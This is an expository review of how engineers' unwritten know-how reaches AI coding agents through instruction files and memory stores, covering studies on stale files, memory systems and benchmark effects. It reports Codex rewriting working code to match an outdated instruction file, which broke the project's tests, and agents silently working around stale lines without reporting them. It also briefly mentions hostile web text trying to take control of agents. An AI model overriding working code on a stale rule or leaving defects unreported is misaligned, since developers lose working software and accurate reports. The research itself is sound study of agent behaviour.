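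The computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar argument about software in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He used "theory" to mean the knowledge that lets a programmer explain how each part of a program relates to the world outside, justify why it is built that way and see how best to change it. He described a group that had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A second group set out to extend it. Although they had the full code, documents discussing the design and advice from the first group, several of their proposals overlooked facilities the compiler already had and would have added patches that spoiled its structure. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted. Some years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's guidance, the original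 structure was still visible, but the later additions had made it ineffective.

Naur argued that a good change depends on seeing how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and that written criteria cannot capture that resemblance. He concluded that a new team cannot recover a program's theory from its documents. With much effort, the team can build its own theory, but that theory may differ from the original. Naur thought it better to discard the old code and let the new team solve the problem from scratch.

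He was reasoning from a few cases he knew, all involving people, who tire of reading. An agent can read far more of a project's code and history than the second group could. But it is not clear that more reading would have helped that group, which already had the relevant documents and could question the authors. A fair test would ask an agent to design the same sort of extension and let the original authors judge the design.

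### The case that writing costs too much

In 2000 the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray objected that scholars had begun to call almost anything unwritten "tacit". They argued that some of this knowledge is already in a text that people have stopped consulting. A group learns its work from a manual and then puts the manual away, so a visitor who doesn't see it assumes the group's skill can't be written down. Much of the rest stays unwritten because the benefits of writing it down don't justify the effort. Developing the terms and models needed to describe the work is hard, but once they exist, each further note takes little effort. People write more down when the work involved shrinks or the benefits grow.

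Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same reasoning to the material that AI learns from. Researchers publish the experiment that worked and leave out the failures, and programmers document an interface but not the debugging behind it, because the effort seems greater than the benefit. *Position* cites Polanyi for this, although he was describing knowledge that people cannot put into words, however hard they try. It also cites an estimate that only 5–20% of an organisation's knowledge exists in documents. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that, since it means counting knowledge that nobody has written down.

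The missing reasons in instruction files support the economists' view. Someone who has just added a prohibition could usually explain why in a few words, but has a motive to leave the explanation out, since the file has to stay short and an agent can obey a rule without understanding it. The laser builders' short wire also looks like a matter of effort and attention, because its length could go into a manual once somebody had recognised that it mattered. Bridgewater's prompts and Naur's compiler are harder for the economists to explain, since in both cases people had tried hard to pass on what they knew in writing.

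### When an agent does the writing

If Cowan, David and Foray are right, much of this know-how should end up in the files once writing takes little effort. To record a piece of it, somebody has to notice that it is worth keeping, phrase it, check it and make sure others can find it. An agent removes almost all the effort of phrasing. About a third of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census already bore some trace of a generator or tool, shared text with other projects, or were created in a commit that carried an agent's signature.

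In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the developers' meaning is preserved when a model writes the file. They let GPT-4o mini look up related text before it wrote, then compared 278 sections by hand with what the developers had written. The model's version fully preserved the intent in 19.4% of sections, partly preserved it in 61.2%, and was missing in 19.4%. The partial matches tended to keep the general purpose but drop an individual requirement or condition. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably summarise a repository much better, but it still couldn't recover a condition that appears nowhere in the repository.

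Run logs also record details without anyone having to notice that they matter. When Claude traced Anthropic's crashing jobs to one debugging option, it tested the settings one by one, and a log of that session would include every setting that turned out to be harmless. Liu and colleagues observe that programmers have never thought such records worth producing. For work that agents do, a lab can have a much fuller account of failed attempts than it had from its engineers. Someone still has to find the useful line among thousands, and a log of an agent's actions doesn't establish why it took them.

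Checking still takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues point out that agent memories do not distinguish a verified procedure from an untested suggestion. They propose "knowledge objects", which store each claim with its evidence, the conditions under which it holds and a record of who has endorsed it. An engineer would still need to read the claim and decide whether it is true, and a lab whose agents write hundreds of notes a day would have to choose which ones she should check. The notes may also become inaccurate as the system changes.

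The agent could also have asked the engineer "Why rack 14?" when she gave the command. She could have typed "technicians were there yesterday, and the last two stalls came after rack work" in a few seconds, and her answer would have preserved the most important part of her diagnosis. Asking would not have captured anything she does without being aware of it, because neither she nor the agent would know what to ask about.

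### An agent that questions the staff

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) simulated an agent that interviews employees to gather know-how. In each run, a program invented a company of 20, 75 or 200 people and gave one of them complete knowledge of a data table. Facts about the table's columns then spread from person to person according to a mathematical model of disease transmission, so that different employees ended up knowing different parts of the table.

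The agent began with the table's name, its column names and the company's official hierarchy. It first asked a junior employee a question, rewrote its description of the table and scored the result. Then it decided whether to continue the conversation or move on. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague next.

The final description mentioned every column, which Zuin and colleagues call full-knowledge recall, in 820 of 864 runs (94.9%). The agent often achieved this without meeting the one fully informed employee, whom it reached in only 14% of runs in companies of 200. An agent can therefore piece together facts from people who each know a few. OpenAI's analysts have a similar problem of scattered knowledge with their 70,000 datasets, but their data agent searches existing messages and documents instead of interviewing people.

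The 94.9% doesn't show that the agent had learned what each column meant, because it had the column names from the start and could mention them all without understanding them. When a model compared the descriptions with the originals, it gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent's own average score for its final descriptions fell from 7.43 to 6.75 out of 10 once it could see the original.

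The simulated employees were a larger limitation. GPT-4o mini played all of them, as well as the agent, and each employee answered from a written description of what they knew. A language model had also written the facts in those descriptions. All the knowledge in the simulation was therefore already in words, and the simulation tested whether an agent can find scattered text by asking for it. Collins's scientists, by contrast, could find the right people, but a go-between who had only heard about the laser couldn't tell them how to build one.

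Real employees would also be busy, and in the simulated companies of 200 people the agent made an average of 36 contacts to document a single table, sometimes returning to the same person. Zuin and colleagues are now trying the method on staff at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work. They mention better documentation in early results but give no figures. Researchers could test the method with real staff by hiding a fault in a test cluster, having the agent interview engineers who had seen that fault before, and giving the agent's notes to an engineer who hadn't.

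### Why engineers might hold back

Unlike the simulated employees, real employees have jobs to lose. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports a consultancy's survey of 4,000 knowledge workers, 35% of whom had withheld knowledge for fear that AI would replace them. Some of them might have withheld it anyway. Sundaresan cites research from 2012 that found employees already commonly hid what they knew from colleagues, and later work that attributes the habit to competition and a sense of owning one's expertise. He thinks most knowledge goes unshared for more ordinary reasons, such as not knowing who could use it.

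In an experiment reported in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Lee, 2026), knowledge workers created materials that contained their expertise, then decided whether to let people or AI systems reuse them. Whether the user would be a person or an AI mainly affected whether participants shared at all, and had much less effect on which parts they shared. They reasoned about helping others when the user would be a person, but with AI they worried about losing control, being replaced and what would happen to the material later.

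Some Chinese companies already ask employees to record their workflows and the logic of their decisions, according to Soha's *Dự án AI Colleague Skill biến kỹ năng số thành tài sản*, a Vietnamese report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*. The companies call this process optimisation, but the report says they use the records to train AI systems that then replace the same employees. It does not name the companies or give the number of jobs lost. Its main subject is Colleague Skill, an open-source tool that turns a person's work chats and documents into skills for an agent. Zhou Tianyi, an engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built the tool in under four hours and recommends it for when a colleague resigns and leaves many documents behind. It attracted more than 8,000 stars on GitHub, but these are a poor guide to how many offices rely on it, since users have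 also made skills of Steve Jobs and the Buddha. The tool also prompted a rival project meant to protect people's knowledge from AI copying.

A lab could try to avoid the problem by recording what people do. Michelle reports that Meta has recorded staff activity to train agents. Recordings capture actions more readily than reasons, and they may make people more guarded. Sundaresan hypothesizes that employees contribute less to a central store when everyone can see and search their contributions. The evidence he reviews is mixed. In one study, monitoring meant to develop employees was associated with more sharing, while monitoring meant to deter misconduct had no significant effect.

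Engineers also have reasons to cooperate. O'Connor notes that staff who help train an AI system can shape it into something useful to them, and may gain more interesting work or higher pay. An engineer who writes a good agent skill for handling stalled jobs may get fewer calls at night. None of the evidence on withholding knowledge comes from people who maintain training clusters, and their expertise may be scarce enough that they feel little threat.

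If some engineers hold back what they know, the lab will have trouble noticing. An engineer can hand over a skill file with every command correct but leave out how she decides which to try first. Her file would look much like everyone else's, since most writers leave out the reasons anyway.

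## Do the files stay true as the system changes?

An instruction can go stale as soon as someone moves a folder or replaces a machine. Researchers have compared the instruction files of several thousand projects with their code. Most of the locations the files give are correct, but a fair number of the rules don't match the code. Agents that run into a stale instruction usually work around it and leave it in place. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-source repositories, not AI labs.

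### Good maps, poor rulebooks

Ghimire and Damian checked path claims and dependency rules in 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. A path claim gives the location of a file or folder, and a dependency rule limits which outside libraries or other parts of the program a given part may use.

A program looked for each of the 41,090 paths and failed to find 2,182 (5.3%). Many of these were placeholders or paths outside the repository rather than mistakes. Ghimire examined 180 of the missing paths by hand and judged 42% of them to be real errors, which puts the estimated error rate for all path claims at 2.2%. The same procedure gave 3.5% for READMEs, which introduce projects to human readers. The margins of error nearly overlap, and Ghimire and Damian regard the two kinds of document as about equally accurate.

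The rules were less accurate. An AI model translated each dependency rule into a form that a program could test, Ghimire reviewed the translations, and the program searched the code for violations. Of 184 rules, 33 (18%) were false on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed false. In 26 of the 33 cases, every line of code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. The true share is probably higher, because a recheck of 40 rules that the program had passed found that the code violated five of them.

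An agent that follows a wrong path gets an error, so whoever moved the folder has a reason to correct the line. Developers or their agents corrected or removed 61% of the path claims that went stale, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. But code that uses a banned library still runs, so nothing draws attention to a rule that has become false.

Many of these rules also describe the system a team wants. One project's file told agents not to use a library called MUI because the team was removing it. The code imported MUI 132 times when the rule appeared and 74 times at the end of the study. The team was evidently making progress, but the code still didn't match the rule. New violations were rare across all the projects, with 14 confirmed in 7,480 commits. Agents had helped with five of those 14, too few to show whether they break rules more often than people do.

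Suppose a lab's instruction file has a rule that agents must start every training job with a new launcher, but a third of the jobs still use the old one. An engineer on the team knows that the switch is unfinished, but an agent investigating a crash may look for the job's records in the new launcher's folder, find nothing and conclude that the job never started. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such a rule as a goal and listing the current exceptions, which would take one more sentence here.

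They also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct at first. About one in a hundred went stale each month. Half of the stale claims they could date had lasted 20 days or less, and they conclude that claims go stale early rather than through slow decay. However, they could observe the median file for only 67 days, so they would have missed most paths that went stale after a year. Labs may rely on the same files for much longer than 67 days.

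### Files that nobody edits and files that keep growing

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing README checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories and found stale references to parts of the code in 23.0% of the repositories. This is compatible with an error rate of 2.2% for path claims, because a single stale reference among dozens is enough for a repository to count toward the 23.0%.

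Many files get little attention after their first version. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files whose histories they analysed. The share may be higher inside companies. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which nobody had changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files since adding them. An unedited file may still be accurate if the project has hardly changed, but the figure is a reason not to assume that private files are in better condition than public ones. Xu and Wu also report that an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's public Codex repository contained, for 24 days, an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

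When people do edit the files, they mostly add to them, which leaves more to check when the system changes. In Chakrabarti's data, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded history, with a net gain of 4.7 per commit, excluding occasional mass rewrites. In 52 files that he followed through a rewrite, the median file lost 73.1% of its instructions but then grew faster than before, at 4.8% per commit instead of 2.8%.

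Different agents read different files, so a project may have several versions of the same instruction. In the more popular half of Shanto and colleagues' sample, 42.2% of the repositories with instruction files had them in more than one format. The researchers compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found that 16.1% gave different guidance. For example, the AGENTS.md in Dawarich, a location-tracking program, tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with one tool, while its CLAUDE.md requires another. Such differences can be deliberate, but they can also arise when someone updates one file and forgets the other. An agent that reads only one of the files can't notice the difference.

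### What agents do with a stale instruction

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested how a stale line in an instruction file affects an agent's work. The study used three real stale lines from active open-source projects. In each case, the maintainers had moved some code, but the old location had stayed in the instruction file through later edits (13 in one project).

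The researchers planted 22 small bugs across the three projects and asked agents to fix them. Each bug came with three versions of the instruction file, one that kept the stale line, one that corrected it and one that left it out. The code and the bug report were the same in all three. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each attempted every combination of bug and file five to seven times, for 732 runs in total.

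| Project | What the stale line gave | Used the old path with the line left stale | With the line removed | With the line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow | A command for running tests | 78 of 80 runs | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| aghub | Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 runs | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| cog | The location of a file | 0 of 84 runs | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used the stale line when their task led them to it. Every pyflow fix ended with a test, so nearly every run used the old test command. No cog task required the file in the stale line, and no agent went looking for it. In aghub, whether agents used the stale line depended on the bug report. When the report described only the general area of the fault, agents looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku looked in the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, although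 the report also gave the right location.

The stale test command failed in a way that was easy to miss. The test folder had moved, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output to a second program that shortened it, so the computer reported that program's success instead of the test command's error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the repair ran no tests.

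The agents still fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs. In a typical run, Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or opening a file) with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no other difference in effort between the stale and corrected lines, and this one was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for making several comparisons. Deleting the line did not reduce Sonnet's effort, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

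Agents used an old path in 133 of the runs with a stale line. They found the current location in 130 of them, typically within a few more calls and mostly by searching the repository. In 21 runs, they mentioned the mismatch in their final message to the user. Sonnet usually mentioned it when it found the folder missing while checking its repair, but never when it found this out earlier, while reproducing the bug. No agent recommended correcting the line, and no instruction file changed in any of the 732 runs.

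The agents were told only to fix a bug, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have corrected the file if asked. In 22 runs Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the aghub file, often explaining that it had left them alone because they were unrelated to the bug. An engineer might want that restraint. The experiment also used only small bugs and two models from the same company. But it does show how a wrong line can survive when only agents use it, because the task still succeeds and nobody has a reason to open the file.

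A person might not correct the file either, but she would probably remember the new folder and might tell a colleague. In its next session, an agent will read the same outdated line, while the correct location sits in the run log, where few people will look.

These agents could also recover because the correct information was in the repository. But agents obeying the outdated ban on machine 14-07 would get no error and find nothing in the code that contradicts it.

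### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu studied conflicts that cause no error. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file required another. For example, the code might record its progress with Python's logging system while the file called for print statements. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project.

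The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. Claude Code and Codex both present the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a hostile sentence in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training leads a model to give a stale line in an instruction file more authority than the code.

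They then added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, Codex stopped rewriting old code, and all the tests passed. Agents also reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the sentence, which gives a person what they need to correct the file.

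In these projects, the file was always the outdated side. Where Ghimire and Damian found rules broken from the start, the code was often out of date instead, and the team was trying to replace it. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions might keep importing MUI because the existing code does so in dozens of places. Neither "follow the file" nor "follow the code" works in both cases, and an agent can't choose correctly unless somebody has written down whether the team is moving towards what the file describes or what the code does.

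### OpenAI's single manual and its replacement

Of the labs' published accounts, Lopopolo's covers upkeep in the most detail. His team first put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md. The file took up context window space that the agent needed for the task and the code. It marked so much as important that nothing stood out. It also went out of date almost at once and people stopped maintaining it, but the agent could not tell which rules still applied. A single block of text was also hard to check automatically.

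The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines, which serves as a table of contents for a folder of documents. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to one another. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code's behaviour and proposes corrections.

Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents left stale lines alone while fixing bugs, so it makes sense to give the upkeep to an agent with no other task. Lopopolo doesn't report how many stale documents the agent finds, how many it misses or how often its corrections are wrong. The agent can also compare a document only with what it can inspect. It could discover that a folder had moved, but it couldn't learn from the code that machine 14-07 had a new network card.

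Lopopolo's engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, which tended to spread because Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository. Agents now do most of this cleanup on a schedule, and a person can review a typical change in less than a minute. This frees the engineers' Fridays, but they also lose a regular chance to read their own system closely enough to notice that a document is wrong.

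### Turning rules into checks

When documenting a rule isn't enough, Lopopolo's team turns it into a linter. The linter reports an error when the code and the rule disagree, so the rule can't go out of date unnoticed, as a sentence in a document can. Ghimire and Damian recommend running checks when someone changes either the instruction file or the code, because so many rules were false from the start.

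The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from older software projects. Ghimire and Damian cite one industrial study in which developers fixed violations before each release when the check ran automatically as part of their normal process. In another, more than half of the violations a tool had detected were still there four months later. Detecting violations is evidently not enough if people can carry on without fixing them.

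Their own study shows how hard the translation can be. Only about half of the sentences that stated a dependency rule were precise enough to test against the code. The program initially reported 51 rules as broken on the day they appeared, and Ghimire confirmed 33 of them. Most of the others were false alarms in which the check did not match the rule's meaning, often because it missed an exception. A team that installed such checks without reviewing them would block legitimate work.

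Simpler checks would have caught the stale lines in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment. The researchers suggest that an agent's software could warn when an instruction file names a path that doesn't exist, and that agents could treat a test run with no tests as a failure. They didn't try either.

A check could also replace the ban on 14-07. Before each job, a program could test every machine's network card under load and leave out any machine that failed. 14-07 would then return to service after its repair without anyone having to remember to lift the ban. But the test would delay each job, and it would detect only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to test for.

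### Recording the reason

Chakrabarti found that files stayed short when a model could record in comments why it had added each instruction, but that experiment used artificial writing tasks. He also ran a smaller test on 11 cases from real repositories. One model reconstructed the reasons for existing instructions from each project's history, and another used those reasons to decide which instructions to delete.

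The second model removed 17.1% of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0% when it didn't. Other models then judged how well an agent's work complied with the instructions that mattered for a set of tasks. Compliance was 44.2% with the file shortened using the reasons, 42.1% with the original file, 37.6% with the file shortened without the reasons and 37.5% after the projects' own rewrites. In Chakrabarti's single run of the test, deleting with the reasons was therefore only slightly better than deleting nothing.

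The reasons have to be correct. In the writing tasks, he gave some models comments from a different task. These models kept their files just as short but met fewer of the hidden requirements, presumably because they deleted instructions that were still needed. If an agent invents a plausible reason for an old rule, the next agent may delete the rule because of it.

Better models alone may not stop the files from growing. Without comments, files maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 ended at 1.7 times the size of the reference set, and those maintained by the more capable Claude Opus 5 ended at 6.7 times. Comments helped Opus the most.

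### Keeping the old versions

Updating an agent's memory has the opposite risk, because a correction can destroy a record that someone will need later. If an agent replaces "14-07 has a faulty card" with "14-07 is working", someone investigating last month's stalls can no longer see why the machine was left out of jobs.

Yehia and colleagues designed Mem++ to avoid this. It keeps documents whole and never overwrites them. When a question concerns a particular date, the system searches only documents from that date or earlier, and the model that answers has to work out which version applied.

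On the paper's test of a fictional organisation, Mem++ scored 57.6 out of 100 with gpt-4.1-mini. Mem0, which replaces an old fact when a new one conflicts with it, scored 36.9. Zep, which keeps dated facts but discards the documents they came from, scored 41.0. However, ordinary retrieval, which finds the passages most similar to the question, scored 55.0, and it did much better than Mem++ on questions about contradictions (75.4 against 47.2). Most of Mem++'s advantage over Mem0 and Zep therefore seems to come from keeping the original text, which a lab can do without a special memory system.

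If a store never loses anything, agents will also keep getting obsolete notes from it. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee, 2026) proposes making such notes dormant. Ordinary searches would skip them, but the system could bring one back if conditions changed and a trial showed that it helped. Permanently retiring a note would require approval, either from its owner or under a policy, and a ledger would record each change and the reason for it. The ban on 14-07 could go dormant after the repair and return if the new card failed. Yash and colleagues have not built or tested the system, and someone would still have to record that the technician had replaced the card.

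## Do written instructions and memories make agents better at the work?

Researchers have compared the same agents with and without instruction files on programming tasks, and the files hardly changed how often the agents succeeded. The files made a very large difference, however, in experiments where they contained something the agent could not have worked out from the code. Facts about a particular training cluster are often of this kind, but most of the tests use open-source projects.

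### Success with and without a file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 438 tasks. Each task described a bug or a new feature, and the agent solved it if its code changes passed a set of tests. Of these tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark drawn from popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so the researchers had each agent write one. They built the other 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added instruction files. The table gives the share of those 138 tasks that each agent solved.

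| Agent and model | No file | File written by the agent | File from the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The agents' own files lowered success by about 2 points on these tasks and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, and chance could easily account for both. The gap of about 4 points between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, so people seem to include something that models leave out. The weakest model gained most from it.

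Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used newer models and fewer tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried each task three times without a file, three times with the full AGENTS.md and three times with wiki pages it could consult. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with either AGENTS.md or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the wiki.

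On most of these tasks an agent either always passed or always failed, so a file had little chance of changing the result. On four tasks that Codex solved only some of the time, it passed 7 of 12 runs without a file and 5 of 12 with each form of guidance. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. According to Khatri's simulation, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

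### Why costs rose in one study and fell in another

Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by the agents themselves raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the newer tasks, and that developers' files raised it too. The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but this rarely changed the outcome. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the files that GPT-5.2 used, the cost fell by about a fifth on the newer tasks, and the success rate did not change significantly.

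Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that agents finished faster and produced less output when they had such a file. Average running time fell from 163 seconds to 130, and average output fell from 5,745 tokens to 4,591, both reductions of about 20%. Median output fell by less (17%), because a small number of very long runs accounted for much of the drop in the average.

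Gloaguen and colleagues added up the price of everything the model read and wrote, whereas the other study's 20% saving in tokens counts only what the model wrote. Khatri suggests that the choice of agent may also explain conflicting results, since a file could decide whether one agent completes a task that another would fail or complete regardless. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude Code, so the choice of agent can't be the whole explanation.

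The file's contents must matter too. One of Khatri's projects, a compiler called opshin, has a warning in its AGENTS.md that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. An engineer who had sat through those tests once would know to avoid them, and the warning passes that know-how on to the agent. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average working time fell from 45 minutes to 34. However, this comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact.

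A count of solved tasks would not show the time that notes save. In the invented example of the stalled training job, an agent with no notes might still find the faulty card by testing all 400 machines under load, but the job would be down for longer.

### What the agent can find in the code

Agents needed little local knowledge for the benchmark tasks. In the 138 newer tasks, a model that could see the real fix had written a detailed description of each problem without revealing the solution. The agents could also read the project's documentation. Eight of the 12 developer-written files described the project's layout, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with a file were not meaningfully quicker to reach the code that needed changing.

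To test whether the instruction files only duplicated the project's documentation, the researchers deleted the documentation and kept the files. The files written by agents then raised success by an average of 2.7% and did better than those written by developers. (The researchers left out Claude Code to save money.) The agents' files contained useful information, but the documentation already included it.

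In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents had to extend a program whose six endpoints, the addresses at which it answers requests, all followed one convention, for example in how they wrote identifiers. The researchers wanted the new code to follow a different one. Without guidance, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol used the wanted convention in none of 60 trials. With a written rule, they used it in 59 of 60. With a code example but no rule, GPT-6 Sol used it every time, but Sonnet did so in only 8 of 30 trials. In separate trials, agents followed the rule all 60 times when it was in an instruction file and all 60 times when it was in the task description.

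The design partly explains the size of this effect, because an agent can't guess a convention that appears nowhere in the project. But an agent couldn't guess much of an engineer's know-how either. The engineer in the invented stall knew that the error message usually names a healthy machine, while someone reading the message would assume that machine was faulty. Agents' readiness to believe the file over the code also made the outdated rules in Xu and Wu's experiment so harmful.

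Benchmarks that only run tests can't detect whether instructions help an agent follow conventions, since code can work while breaking them. Ghimire and Damian cite a study that directly measured how well code conformed to a design and found that giving the model an architecture document improved conformity.

### Prohibitions and random rules

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that expert-chosen rules raised an agent's success rate by 13.8 percentage points on a selected subset of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. Random rules raised it by the same amount, so the gain may have little to do with know-how. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?*, describes more than 5,000 runs and a collection of 25,532 rules from 679 files on GitHub.

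If random rules help as much as expert ones, the gain can't depend on the experts' knowledge of the project. Having any rules at all may make the agent more careful in general. So if an agent with an instruction file does better than one without, that doesn't show that the file's content helped. A fairer test would give the second agent a file of similar length from an unrelated project.

When Zhang and colleagues tested rules one at a time, every rule that helped was a prohibition, and every rule that did harm was a positive directive. Prohibitions often record an agent's past mistakes, and some apply more widely than others. "Do not refactor unrelated code", one of the helpful rules, is good advice in any project, but the ban on machine 14-07 would be useless on another cluster.

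### Following an instruction through a session

An instruction helps only while the agent keeps following it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code a rule it would never follow by accident. Every new or changed function (a named block of code that does one job) had to begin with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. Without the rule, none of 1,669 functions had the comment.

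The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule within it, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference. The evidence for no effect is good for length and contradiction but weaker for position and number of files. The result for length doesn't support Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, but it concerns one very simple rule. A long file of rules that each need judgement may be harder to follow.

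Adherence did fall as the agent wrote more code. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. Suppose an agent complies 90% of the time on its first function, which is odds of 9 to 1. At a constant rate of decline, the odds on the fifteenth function would be

9 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 4

or 4 to 1, which means that it complies about 80% of the time. The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan had not planned this analysis in advance. The kind of task also made a large difference, with a gap of 26.2 points in compliance between two of them.

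These sessions were short, with a median of 14 turns, while an agent debugging a cluster may work for hours. If adherence also falls in those longer sessions, an agent that launches fifteen jobs might exclude 14-07 from the first and include it in the last. An automatic test of each machine before a job starts would not have this weakness.

### Facts that belong to one organisation

Models are trained on a great deal of public Python code but not on a company's internal rules. Kirchdorfer and colleagues describe an agent given an invoice that doesn't match the order. One company document allows price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers, and another requires any difference involving medical equipment to go to compliance staff. The agent couldn't work out either rule from general skill.

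OrgMemBench, which Yehia and colleagues used to compare memory systems, tests for facts of this kind about a fictional organisation. A model grades the answers against a list of expected points. Even when gpt-4.1-mini received the entire record at once, it scored only 17.8 out of 100 overall and zero on questions about decisions that had replaced earlier ones. When Mem++ chose the documents, gpt-4.1-mini scored 67.7 on those questions.

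Yehia and colleagues take this to mean that a full record is not enough to establish which version of a decision is in force. The cause may be simpler, because in another of their experiments the answering model read only the first 40,000 characters of its input. If the same limit applied here, the model probably never read most of the record.

A stronger model did not raise the overall score: Mem++ scored 57.0 with Sonnet 4.6, about the same as with gpt-4.1-mini. The search method mattered far more. When the researchers turned off search by meaning, the system relied mainly on a search that required all of a question's main words to appear, and Sonnet's score fell to 21.3, although every document was still in the store. Small gaps between systems are weak evidence of a real difference, because one change that left the retrieved text identical still moved the score by 2.0 points. Mem++ led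 ordinary retrieval by only 2.6.

Memory almost certainly helps more with facts like these than an instruction file helps with public code, because a model without the documents could not know what a fictional company had decided. OrgMemBench doesn't measure how much more, because every condition gives the model at least some access to the documents. It also tests answers to questions, and an agent might recall a rule correctly but still misapply it when doing a task. OpenAI compared its data agent with and without memory on a real task, but on only one.

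Agents that build memories from their own work also have to choose what to keep. *From Knowledge to Noise* (2025) examines the pitfalls of this kind of memory in a software agent called CTIM-Rover. A model reviews past attempts, adds rules, votes existing ones up or down and rewrites those that aren't general enough. This process favours advice that applies to many tasks. A fact about one network card might not be kept, even though it could save hours the next time the card fails.

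*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), a team's field report on its own agents, found that they followed specific rules more reliably than general guidance. None of the errors the team had written rules against recurred in 11 recorded sessions. But the team had no comparison group, so it could not tell whether those errors would have recurred without the rules.

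### What a null result means

If a file makes no difference in a test, the agent may have recovered the same knowledge from the code. Losing the file would then mean spending some time and money to recover that knowledge again, but the lab would keep the know-how as long as it kept the code. Alternatively, nobody may have written down the knowledge the task required, in which case it is still only in the engineers' heads and the lab would lose it when they left.

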